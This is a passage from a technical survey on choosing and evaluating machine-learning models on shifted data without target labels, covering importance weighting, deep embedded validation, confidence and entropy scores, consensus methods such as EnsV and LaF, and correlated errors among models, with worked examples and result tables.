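| Effect of one older patient on estimated accuracy | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| Effective sample size | 500 | 28 |
| Chance of wrongly choosing A | 4% | 37% |

The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative. The chances in the last row assume that the two models err independently.

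With only ten older patients, a single patient can change a model's estimated accuracy by more than B's true lead. If both models get seven of the ten right, the weighted accuracies are 0.79 for A and 0.77 for B, so we would choose A.

This example assumes that the weights are known, but they usually have to be estimated. You et al. train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, an input gets the weight (1 − s)/s, where s is this classifier's probability that the input came from the source. A probability of 0.25 gives a weight of 3, 0.02 gives 49 and 0.01 gives 99. The largest weights are therefore very sensitive to small differences in s.

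On VisDA, the contest with synthetic and real pictures, You and colleagues computed such weights from the features of a general pretrained network. Weighting made the choice much worse: the model chosen by the weighted estimate had an accuracy of 54.7%, compared with 66.4% for the one chosen by plain source error. The best model in the pool had 72.6%.

### Deep embedded validation

You and colleagues designed deep embedded validation (DEV) to keep the weights under control. For each candidate, the procedure is:

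1. Run the candidate on the source and target data and record its features, the internal numbers from which it computes its answers.
2. Train a small classifier to distinguish source features from target features.
3. Convert that classifier's probabilities into a weight for each held-out source example.
4. Average the weighted losses and correct the result for the average weight.

Adaptation usually makes source and target features more alike, which brings the weights closer to 1. Weights near 1 help limit the variance of the weighted loss, according to a bound that You and colleagues take from earlier work. In its simplest form, for losses between 0 and 1, the variance of one weighted loss is at most the mean squared weight minus the squared target risk. The mean squared weight is 2 for the first clinic in the table and 36 for the second.

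The correction in the fourth step uses the fact that the weights average exactly 1 over the whole source distribution. A sample with a higher average contains too many heavily weighted examples. The corrected score is

DEV risk = mean(wℓ) − b [mean(w) − 1], with b = Cov(wℓ, w)/Var(w)

Suppose the second clinic's sample happens to include 13 older patients instead of 10, and A is wrong on five of them and on 8% of the younger ones. The weights then average 1.18, and the uncorrected risk is 0.33. The correction lowers it to 0.26, which is A's true risk. Statisticians call this technique a control variate. It removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the weighted losses and the weights. It can't help if A happens to make fewer errors than expected on those 13 patients.

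On VisDA, DEV selected a model with 72.4% accuracy, almost equal to the best in the pool. Without the correction, it selected one with 70.2%. In three further tests, on digits and office objects, the models it selected were on average within half a point of the best.

Using features instead of inputs, however, adds the assumption that inputs with the same features have the same label frequencies in both contexts. Adaptation can break this assumption by aligning the wrong classes. If a model gives target cats the features of source dogs, the two sets of features look alike and the weights stay close to 1. The DEV risk is then close to the source risk, although the model mislabels every cat. Each candidate also has its own features and therefore its own weights, so errors in the weights no longer cancel in comparisons between candidates.

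Setinek and colleagues found that no selection rule, including DEV, was consistently the best. Their simulations satisfy covariate shift because the input parameters fully determine the output. But their source and target parameter ranges don't overlap, so the true ratio q(x)/p(x) is zero for every source example, and importance weighting is not valid on the raw inputs.

The increase in error from imperfect selection still looks small in the main results. On the four tasks, the best pairings of adaptation method and selection rule had normalised errors of 0.199, 0.055, 0.043 and 0.365, compared with 0.195, 0.053, 0.043 and 0.348 when target labels guided the choice of model. However, identifying the best pairing also required target labels. An engineer would have had to choose a pairing beforehand, and could expect a larger increase.

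### Mean confidence and entropy

Without source data, the simplest score is a model's mean confidence on the target data, which is the probability it gives its top class for each input, averaged over all inputs. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025), a study of reusing older models in IT operations, describes a rule called Consistent Relative Confidence that ranks candidates by this average. The rule relies on more confident models also being more accurate.

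A simple example shows how that can fail. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. In a yes-or-no classifier, doubling the logits squares the odds, so a confidence of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 0.94, or 16 to 1. No answer changes, so the accuracy stays the same. If A has an accuracy of 0.74 and gives every answer with a confidence of 0.74, doubling its logits raises its mean confidence to 0.89. A then scores higher than B despite being less accurate, because B is well calibrated, with an accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.79.

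Ordinary training can produce similar differences. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes overconfidence as common in neural networks. When some classes have far more training examples than others, networks tend to be overconfident about the common classes and underconfident about the rare ones. Two candidates trained on differently balanced data can therefore differ in mean confidence for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

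Entropy uses all of the probabilities, not only the highest. For one input it is −Σ p log p, summed over the classes, and a lower average over the inputs counts as better. The probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, while 0.8, 0.2 and 0 have an entropy of 0.50, although the confidence is 0.8 in both cases. Entropy relies on much the same assumption as confidence. A model that puts every input in the same class with complete certainty gets the best possible score, zero.

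Cygert and colleagues encountered such models when they compared methods of test-time adaptation, which update a model on unlabelled data as the data arrive. One popular method, TENT, updates the model to lower its entropy. On a set of corrupted photographs in 100 classes, the version of TENT with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 5.3%, compared with 60.2% for the best version and 53.6% for the model without adaptation. For AdaContrast, which has a different training objective, the version with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 63.7%, close to the best at 64.4%. So entropy worked much worse as a score for models already trained to lower it.

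### Correcting confidence with source labels

If labelled source data are available, they show how overconfident each candidate was there. The method called difference of confidences assumes that the model will be overconfident by the same amount in the new context:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy + (mean target confidence − mean source confidence)

Temperature scaling is similar, but it divides all the logits by a constant, chosen so that mean confidence equals accuracy on the source data.

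Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, estimates accuracy by counting answers instead of averaging probabilities. It sets a confidence threshold on the source data so that the share of answers above it equals the source accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target answers above the same threshold.

For example, suppose a model is right on eight of ten source inputs, and its confidences there and on ten target inputs are:

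- Source: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58
- Target: 0.98, 0.93, 0.89, 0.83, 0.77, 0.72, 0.69, 0.64, 0.60, 0.55

Eight source confidences must lie above the threshold, so any threshold between 0.66 and 0.74 works. At 0.70, six target confidences lie above it, which gives an estimated accuracy of 0.60. The mean target confidence gives a second estimate, 0.76. The source accuracy is 0.80 and the mean source confidence is 0.838, so difference of confidences gives 0.80 + 0.76 − 0.838, or about 0.72. Only target labels could show which of the three estimates is closest to the model's true accuracy.

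The threshold only needs to have as many mistakes above it as right answers below it. It doesn't have to separate the two completely, so the two source mistakes could be at 0.97 and 0.81. The method also needs this balance to hold in the target. If a change makes the model confidently wrong, the method counts those mistakes as right answers because they are above the threshold.

Thresholding solves the problem of the doubled logits. Doubling the logits of a yes-or-no classifier keeps its confidences in the same order, so the threshold rises with them and the same number of answers lies above it. An overconfident model can still get the highest score if it is overconfident only in the new context.

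A more elaborate version of difference of confidences learns the correction by fitting a regression between the change in confidence and the change in accuracy across many samples of the source data. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, shows that this is difficult under covariate shift. For label shift, Moreo could imitate future changes by drawing source samples with different class frequencies. For covariate shift, Moreo could not imitate the new domain without its labels, so the regression had to learn from 100 ordinary source samples, which differ only by chance.

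Moreo also proves that predicting accuracy under shift is equivalent to calibrating a classifier on the target and to estimating the class frequencies there. A perfect solution to any of the three would solve the other two, so we can't avoid the calibration problem by estimating accuracy instead.

### Scores for variety and clustering

Several scores are designed to rule out a model that gives the same answer to everything. One is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a matrix of predictions with one row per input and one column per class. For four inputs and two classes, a model that is certain of the first class every time scores 2. A model that is certain and gives each class to two inputs scores 2.83, and one that is undecided about everything scores 1.41. Entropy can't distinguish the two certain models. The nuclear norm relies on the target containing a reasonable mix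 of classes. If nearly all the patients are healthy, a model that correctly gives nearly everyone the same answer gets a low score.

Soft neighbourhood density is high when each target input has many close neighbours in the model's feature space with similar predictions. The theory is that a good model groups inputs of the same class together. But a model that puts everything in one dense cluster also gets a high score, as Cygert and colleagues note. Other clustering scores, such as the V-measure, rate how well two groupings of the same inputs match. They have a similar weakness, because a model can form neat groups and still assign them the wrong classes.

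### How well the scores pick a model

For years, many results in domain adaptation were of little use for judging these scores. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) summarises work by Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, including a 2022 benchmark of validation methods. Musgrave and colleagues checked published code and found that many studies had tuned their models with the target's test labels, which a real user would not have. None of the label-free scores they tested correlated strongly with accuracy, and the differences between the scores were large compared with those between the adaptation algorithms.

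Ericsson and colleagues then tested 15 scores on 21 transfers between image datasets. For each transfer, they trained six adaptation algorithms with ten settings each and saved 20 versions of the model from each run, giving 200 candidates per algorithm. For each score, they measured the accuracy of the model it picked and the rank correlation between the score and the true accuracy over all candidates. They also applied the scores to ordinary models trained only on source data. The table shows some of the results, with accuracies in per cent.

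| Score | Accuracy of chosen adapted model | Rank correlation | Accuracy of chosen ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle choice | 69.9 | – | 65.6 |
| V-measure | 66.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 |
| Source accuracy | 65.6 | 0.50 | 63.5 |
| Nuclear norm | 64.3 | 0.35 | 54.9 |
| Entropy | 62.1 | 0.30 | 49.2 |
| CORAL (feature distance) | 56.3 | −0.47 | 49.3 |
| MMD (feature distance) | 51.6 | 0.30 | 63.7 |
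| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5 | −0.15 | 32.5 |

Among adapted models, choosing by V-measure gave a regret of 3.6 points, and choosing by source accuracy gave 4.3. Choosing an adapted model by entropy gave 62.1%, which is worse than skipping adaptation and choosing an ordinary model by source accuracy. These figures make the scores look slightly better than they are, because Ericsson and colleagues used whichever part of the data suited each score best.

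The last column is closer to the situation of someone choosing among finished models. There, choosing by V-measure gave a regret of 17.6 points, compared with 2.1 for source accuracy. MMD, which measures the distance between source and target features, did slightly better than source accuracy here but far worse among the adapted models. The pool of ordinary models was narrow, with ten learning rates on each source dataset, so these results are weak evidence about pools of models with different designs or training data.

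The table also shows that rank correlation is a poor substitute for regret. MMD had a positive correlation and CORAL a clearly negative one, yet the models chosen by CORAL were 4.7 points more accurate than those chosen by MMD. This can happen because the correlation reflects all 200 candidates, including many that nobody would use, while only the candidate with the best score is chosen.

Adding the unadapted model to the pool as a safe option did not reliably prevent bad choices. Ericsson and colleagues tried this in a further test on 12 transfers between drawings, clip art, product pictures and photographs, where the unadapted model had an accuracy of 56.5%. For one adaptation method, selecting by entropy still gave an average accuracy of 4.8%, because badly damaged models had better entropy scores than the unadapted model.

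Cygert and colleagues compared the model each score selected with the median candidate, the one in the middle of the pool by true accuracy. Across 30 combinations of adaptation method and dataset, selecting by source accuracy did at least as well as the median in 15. Soft neighbourhood density did so in 13, as did a consistency score, which checks whether a model gives similar predictions for distorted copies of the same image. Entropy did so in only eight. None of these scores equalled the oracle choice in more than four combinations.

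Choosing different scores for different kinds of model worked better. The consistency score suited methods that minimise entropy, and neighbourhood density suited methods that train for consistency, usually coming within a few points of the oracle choice. But this pattern did not hold when Cygert and colleagues made the adaptation harder, for example by running it for longer. These pools also contained models that adaptation had ruined, so a wrong choice could be far worse than one among ordinary finished models.

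### How well the scores estimate accuracy

Most of the newest studies instead measure the difference between a model's estimated and true accuracy. *ALSA* (2025), for example, presents a logit-based estimator that stayed within 10 points of the true accuracy on every dataset, while the methods it was compared with missed by more than that on at least one. The estimator also closely tracked the accuracy of models on a citation dataset from year to year.

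In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues examined 6,572 test settings in image classification and medical image segmentation. For classification, they used three tasks and 197 shifts, including artificial corruptions and skin photographs from other hospitals. Accuracy estimates based on temperature scaling were off by an average of 7.3 points, those based on difference of confidences by 10.4, and those based on thresholded confidence by 4.4.

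They then fitted a separate correction for each predicted class, to allow for overconfidence about common classes. This reduced the three errors to 7.1, 9.8 and 3.5 points. Combining thresholding with temperature scaling reduced the error further, to 2.9 points. The gain was larger in a test with only the two rarest classes, but the average error was still 21.7 points, down from 27.0. Li and colleagues recommend a small labelled sample when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed.

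An average error of about 3 points is small enough for many decisions about whether to use a model at all. When two models are compared, errors of that size can make the estimated gap between them wrong by anywhere from 0 to 6 points, depending on how much the errors cancel. Li and colleagues mostly tested one trained model per task in many contexts, so their results don't show how often the errors of competing models cancel.

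The errors were much larger in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), a study of radar at sea. Zang and colleagues used 71 hourly recordings made over about three days off Yantai, China, as the waves and their echoes changed. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points. They averaged the gaps within bands of true error rate and then gave every band equal weight, so the rare recordings on which a detector failed badly together count as much as the many easy ones.

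| Method | Target or no target | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The last two methods, which the paper introduces, compare the detector's probabilities with the class frequencies in the training data. Suppose half the training echoes come from targets, and on ten new echoes the detector reports one target and nine empty patches of sea, each with a confidence of 0.95. Mean confidence implies an error rate of 5%. Optimal transport matches the ten predictions to five "target" labels and five "no target" labels so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Four of the "no target" predictions must be matched to "target" labels, with a mismatch of 0.95 each, and the other six matches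 have a mismatch of 0.05 each. The average mismatch is 0.41, so the estimated error rate is 41%. If half the new echoes come from targets, the detector must have missed at least four, and its true error rate is at least 40%.

The method depends on the class frequencies staying the same. When only one new echo in ten comes from a target, the estimate is 41% even if the detector is right every time. Zang and colleagues argue that in their setting performance falls mainly because the sea clutter changes, while the mix of targets stays roughly constant. The assumption would be wrong in the influenza example, because the share of patients with the illness rises in January.

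The poor estimates in the radar study might still have been good enough for choosing a detector. The confidence methods underestimated high error rates much more than low ones, which made bad detectors look closer to good ones but doesn't by itself change their order. The eight detectors came from calm and rough conditions and would have been natural candidates for each hour. But Zang and colleagues compared the estimates only with the true error rates, and did not test which detector each method would have chosen.

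## Comparing the candidates with one another

A confidently wrong model can do well on scores that use only its own outputs. Comparing it with the other candidates can reveal its errors, because they may answer differently on the inputs it gets wrong. Several methods therefore treat agreement with the other candidates as evidence of accuracy. Most need only the candidates' answers on the target data, but they rely on the candidates making different mistakes.

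### The consensus label as an answer key

The simplest approach is to build a consensus label for each target input and score the candidates against these labels. *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calls its version ensemble-based validation, or EnsV. For each input, EnsV averages the probabilities that the candidates give to each class and uses the class with the highest average as the label. It then selects the candidate whose predictions match these labels most often.

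Averaging differs from a majority vote because confident models count for more. If three models give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and "dog" the remainder, the majority vote is "dog" because two of the three predict it. The average probability of "cat" is 0.57, so averaging gives the label "cat".

A consensus label can be wrong fairly often and still put the models in the right order. Take a yes-or-no task, a consensus that is right with probability c, and a model with accuracy a whose errors are unrelated to those of the consensus. The model matches the consensus when both are right or both are wrong:

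match rate = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + (2c − 1)a

With two classes, if the consensus has accuracy c = 0.9, a lead of 0.05 in accuracy becomes a lead of 0.04 in match rate. If c is 0.6, the lead shrinks to 0.01, and if c is below 0.5, the more accurate model has the lower match rate. With more than two classes, two wrong answers agree with probability s, and a model with accuracy a has a match rate of ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)s. This rises with a as long as c is above s/(1 + s). With ten classes and evenly scattered errors, s is about 1/9, so the more accurate model has the higher match rate if the consensus is right more than 10% of the time.

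Hu, Luo and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction has a lower log loss than the worst model in the pool. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Because log loss is convex, the averaged prediction's loss is below the models' average loss, which is below the worst model's loss. But the proof doesn't cover the model that EnsV then selects. Suppose two near-copies of one model are wrong on the same 30% of inputs, a third model is always right, and all three answer with a confidence of about 0.9. The averaged prediction is also wrong on those inputs, so EnsV selects one of the near-copies, even though the averaged prediction has a lower loss than either.

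In Hu, Luo and colleagues' experiments, most pools contained seven versions of one adaptation algorithm that differed in a single setting. EnsV never selected the worst version in 131 standard tasks. Entropy selected it in 15 of those tasks, soft neighbourhood density in 33, and source error in 16 of the 110 tasks on which they tested it. Picking at random from seven versions would select the worst in about 16 of 110 tasks, so source error was no better than chance at avoiding it.

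EnsV also came close to the best model. On pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the models it selected had an average accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 70.7% for the oracle choice and 66.3% for models chosen by source error. The results were less consistent when the target contained classes missing from the source. For a transfer from art to clip art, the selected model scored 38.4 on a measure that combines accuracy on known classes with detection of unknown ones. That was far above the worst model's 1.0, but the best model scored 67.0, so the regret was almost 29 points.

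### Estimating each model's skill

A plain vote counts weak and strong models equally. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *LaF*, present a labelling-free method that estimates which votes deserve more trust:

1. Drop every input on which all the models agree, since it can't separate them.
2. Give each remaining input a provisional label by majority vote, and give each model a provisional skill, the share of these labels it matches.
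3. Using the current skills, calculate how likely each possible label is for each input. Then adjust the skills to fit those probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.
4. Rank the models by skill.

The third step is expectation-maximisation, a standard way to estimate two sets of unknowns that depend on each other. After a few rounds, agreeing with a skilled model counts more than agreeing with a weak one.

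LaF also gives each input a number α, and a model with skill β is right on that input with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). When α is 1, models with skills of 2 and 1 are right with probability 0.88 and 0.73. When α is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.52, so the input gives little evidence about either model. The paper calls α the difficulty of the input, but in this formula a larger α makes a right answer more likely, so α measures how easy the input is.

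Hu, Guo and colleagues tested LaF on 165 models for images, text and program code. The table shows the three datasets with natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, Amazon reviews by new reviewers, and Java programs by new authors. Rank correlation is 1 if LaF's order matches the true order and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Dataset | Accuracy range of the pool, % | Rank correlation | Found the best model |
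|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, original | 75.7–77.3 | 0.39 | No |
| Wildlife, shifted | 65.3–76.8 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Amazon, original | 73.6–74.8 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Amazon, shifted | 71.4–72.4 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Java, original | 64.7–87.4 | 0.96 | No |
| Java, shifted | 57.2–81.7 | 0.85 | No |

On the original Amazon data, the best competing method reached a correlation of only 0.48 with 180 labels. On the shifted Java programs, however, none of LaF's top three models was among the true top three, despite a correlation of 0.85.

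The Dawid–Skene model mentioned earlier can represent a candidate that is good at one class and poor at another, which a single skill number per candidate can't. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives each judge a table of errors, now called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. Expectation-maximisation estimates the matrices and the class frequencies together.

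Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the majority is probably wrong. Category 1 makes up 20% of the items and category 2 makes up 80%. Two annotators answer "1" and a third answers "2". When the truth is category 1, they give these answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. When it is category 2, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The two explanations therefore have weights of

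- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of category 1 is 0.00975/0.08655, or 0.11, although two of the three annotators chose it.

The extra detail requires many more estimates, since each model's matrix has 15,750 free entries when there are 126 classes. Expectation-maximisation can also settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess, which is usually the majority vote. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, the method can't recover the truth if too many of the annotators are systematically wrong.

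### Accuracies from agreement rates

The earlier rule for finding the accuracies of yes-or-no models from their agreement rates follows from a short calculation. If two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ make independent errors, then

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The right-hand side is the product of the models' edges, where an edge is twice the accuracy minus one. Take models P, Q and R with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and therefore edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. P and Q agree on 0.74 of the inputs, P and R on 0.66, and Q and R on 0.62. The three products of edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.

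Someone who sees only the agreement rates can work backwards. Multiplying the two products that involve P and dividing by the third leaves the square of P's edge:

edge of P = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

P's accuracy is therefore 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Q and 0.7 for R.

This formula also needs each model to be equally accurate on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. Two models that answer "no" to everything agree on every input without having any skill. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, remove this requirement by using covariances instead of agreement rates, with answers coded as +1 and −1. A model that never changes its answer has zero covariance with every other. They prove that, if errors are independent within each class,

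covariance = (2b₁ − 1)(2b₂ − 1)(1 − d²)

Here b₁ and b₂ are balanced accuracies, each the average of a model's accuracy on the two classes, and d is the difference between the two class frequencies. The last factor is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Ten models give 45 covariances for only ten unknown edges, and in a finite sample no set of edges fits all of them exactly. Parisi and colleagues arrange the covariances in a table, fill in the diagonal with estimates, and compute the table's leading eigenvector. Its entries are proportional to the edges, so sorting them ranks the models. Changing the sign of every edge leaves the products unchanged, so the calculation gives the same result for a pool that is 90% right as for one that is 90% wrong. Parisi and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that most of the models beat chance. *Estimating the accuracies of multiple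 classifiers without labeled data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2015) adds a similar calculation on triples of models, again assuming independent errors.

### When models share mistakes

Now suppose that Q and R learned from similar data and agree on 0.80 of the inputs instead of 0.62. Their accuracies and their agreement rates with P stay the same. Q and R are now both wrong on 15% of inputs, compared with 6% when their errors were independent. The third product rises from 0.24 to 0.60, and the formula gives estimated accuracies of about 0.75 for P, 0.97 for Q and 0.82 for R. P, the best model, now ranks last, and choosing Q gives a regret of 0.10.

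Comparing each model with the majority vote leads to the same mistake. P matches the majority on 80% of inputs, Q on 94% and R on 86%. With three yes-or-no models that beat chance, the vote and the formula always rank them in the same order.

Q needs to share only slightly more errors with R to overtake P. This happens once Q and R agree on more than 66% of inputs, which is P's agreement rate with R. At that threshold, Q and R are both wrong on 8% of inputs instead of 6%, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.11.

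Correlations among current language models are higher than that. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models from five families judge true and false claims. On false claims, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25. They also tested probes, which are small classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families.

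If every pair among P, Q and R had a correlation of 0.26, the formula would give 0.90, 0.88 and 0.79, which narrows the gaps but keeps the right order. If Q and R came from the same family and had a correlation of 0.36, it would give 0.87, 0.91 and 0.81, and Q would wrongly rank first. The danger for selection is therefore greater when some candidates share more mistakes than others. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within families), but a difference that is minor for that purpose can still change a ranking.

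*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The strongest models in a pool may therefore give the same answers in a vote even when they are wrong, so the vote may help to rule out weak candidates but not to choose among the strong ones.

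*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports an even higher rate, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. So the best model was right and the majority wrong on at least 6% of the questions, and scoring by consensus labels would mark those correct answers wrong.

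Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with their opposites. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. The check misses the error when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because each model's answers are consistent. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check caught between 30% and 78% of their shared errors. It can reveal that the candidates share mistakes, but only on tasks with questions that can be paired in this way.

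### Agreement on the line and the disagreement equality

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of neural networks on source and target data. It found that when the networks' target accuracy rises linearly with their source accuracy, the rate at which pairs agree on target data also rises linearly with the rate at which they agree on source data, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Because agreement can be measured without labels, researchers can use it to estimate the line for accuracy.

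Suppose pairs that agree on 0.90 of the source data agree on 0.75 of the target data, and pairs that agree on 0.80 of the source data agree on 0.60 of the target data. The line through these points predicts a target accuracy of 0.675 for a model with a source accuracy of 0.85. (Baek and colleagues fit the line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1.)

The basic version ranks models in the same order as source accuracy, because it predicts every model's accuracy from a single rising line. It therefore adds nothing to source accuracy for choosing a model, and is more useful for checking whether the source ranking holds in the new setting. If the agreement rates are widely scattered instead of forming a line, the ranking probably doesn't hold.

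Baek and colleagues found the pattern in neural networks but not in other kinds of classifier. It can also be absent among models fine-tuned from one large pretrained model. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), Mehra, Saxena and colleagues found that it appeared reliably among such models only if each fine-tuning run started with a different random output layer. Varying the order or selection of the training data was not enough.

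Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that two training runs of the same network with different random seeds disagree on about as many test inputs as either run gets wrong. This generalisation disagreement equality holds because the runs are calibrated, meaning that the share of runs giving an answer matches how often that answer is correct. For example, if 80% of runs answer "yes" on each of a group of yes-or-no inputs, "yes" is correct for 80% of those inputs. A random run is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two random runs disagree with the same probability.

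If "yes" is correct for only 60% of those inputs in the new context, the error rate rises to 0.44, while the disagreement rate stays at 0.32. Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed that this is a practical problem, because calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, and checking calibration on new data requires labels. The equality also requires a second training run for every candidate, which someone choosing among downloaded models usually can't get.

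### A comparison on 26 tasks

Kay and colleagues compared these ideas with the scores that rate each candidate separately. Their method, CODA, uses a few labels, but its starting estimate, the consensus prior, needs none. To calculate this prior, CODA adds up the models' probabilities to form consensus labels, as EnsV does. It then compares each model's predictions with those labels to fill in a confusion matrix, blends the matrix with a generic one so that small samples have less influence, and calculates the probability that each model is the best.

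Twelve of the tasks transfer object recognition between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. Each task has a pool of 200 models, with 20 saved versions from each of ten adaptation algorithms. The table gives regrets in percentage points for the transfer from photographs to sketches, then the average and largest regret over all twelve tasks.

| Method | Photographs to sketches | Average | Largest |
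|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Deep embedded validation | 4.6 | 17.5 | 49.3 |
| Entropy | 3.1 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.1 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| EnsV | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Consensus prior | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

Both consensus methods beat source validation on average, though EnsV by less than half a point. Deep embedded validation was by far the worst, although it had come within half a point of the best model in three of its designers' own tests.

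The ranking of methods was less stable elsewhere. On wildlife photographs, source validation had a regret of 9.8 points, the consensus prior 6.1 and EnsV 0.9. The order reversed on tumour detection in tissue images, where source validation had a regret of 4.3 points, the consensus prior 11.3 and EnsV 13.1. Without labels, nobody could have known which method would do best on each task.

Kay and colleagues report that the consensus prior matched or beat earlier methods on 20 of the 26 tasks, but their figures show that this count excludes source validation. Including it lowers the count to 17. Nine of these are ties with EnsV on tasks where the models supplied only final answers, so EnsV was the only competitor and both methods started from the same majority vote. Over all 26 tasks, the average regret was 2.9 points for the consensus prior and 3.2 for EnsV.

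Both methods did much worse on tasks with two classes. The consensus prior had an average regret of 5.6 points on the eight two-class tasks and 1.7 on the other 18. The largest regret, 14.8 points for both methods, was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The worse results on two-class tasks fit the match-rate formula, since with two classes any two wrong answers to the same question are identical. But the tasks also differed in their pools and data, so the number of classes may not fully explain the gap.

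Unequal class frequencies also caused errors. On a task of detecting toxic comments, the best model correctly classified 98% of the common class and 54% of the rare one. The consensus prior gave too much weight to the rare class, which made this model look worse than it was and led to a regret of 4.7 points.

### Which pools suit a consensus

A consensus is safest when the pool is large, most of its models are reasonably accurate, and their mistakes have different causes. Hu, Guo and colleagues found that most of LaF's good rankings came from pools with an average accuracy above 50%. Bad rankings were common when the models were nearly tied, but then a wrong choice makes little difference. On the original wildlife photographs, LaF's correlation was only 0.39, but no model was more than 1.6 points below the best.

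With only two models, there is no majority. On a yes-or-no task, the average follows whichever model is more confident, so EnsV selects the model that is more confident on more of the disputed inputs. EnsV then has the same weakness as mean confidence. Hu, Luo and colleagues say that EnsV may fail when the pool contains one good and one poor model, or mostly poor models.

Another problem is that public repositories contain many versions of the same popular models. Five fine-tuned copies of one model can outvote four independent ones. Averaging the answers within each family first would give every family one vote, but it wouldn't remove mistakes that several families share.

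The stand-in labels can also come from a model outside the pool. In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) split the source data in half, then train the candidates on one half and a separate labelling model on the other. They fit the labelling model more closely to its data than usual, which makes its labels noisier but reduces systematic error. This helps because systematic error can favour the candidates that share it, whereas random noise tends to average out over many inputs. Their guarantees cover only covariate shift, since a labelling model trained on source data can't learn a new relation between inputs and labels.

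### When drift affects most of the pool

Drift that damages only a few models makes them easier to identify. The new camera locations widened the accuracy range of the wildlife models from 1.5 to 11.5 points, and LaF's correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.91. But drift that damages most of the models can make a consensus useless. Hu, Guo and colleagues tested 30 classifiers on increasingly blurred handwritten digits, and compared LaF's rankings with rankings based on a random sample of 30 to 180 labelled images.

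| Blur level | Accuracy of worst and best model, % | Rank correlation, LaF | Rank correlation, labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6 and 95.7 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 31.8 and 84.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 9.7 and 43.4 | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3.7 and 20.5 | −0.07 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.0 and 18.3 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

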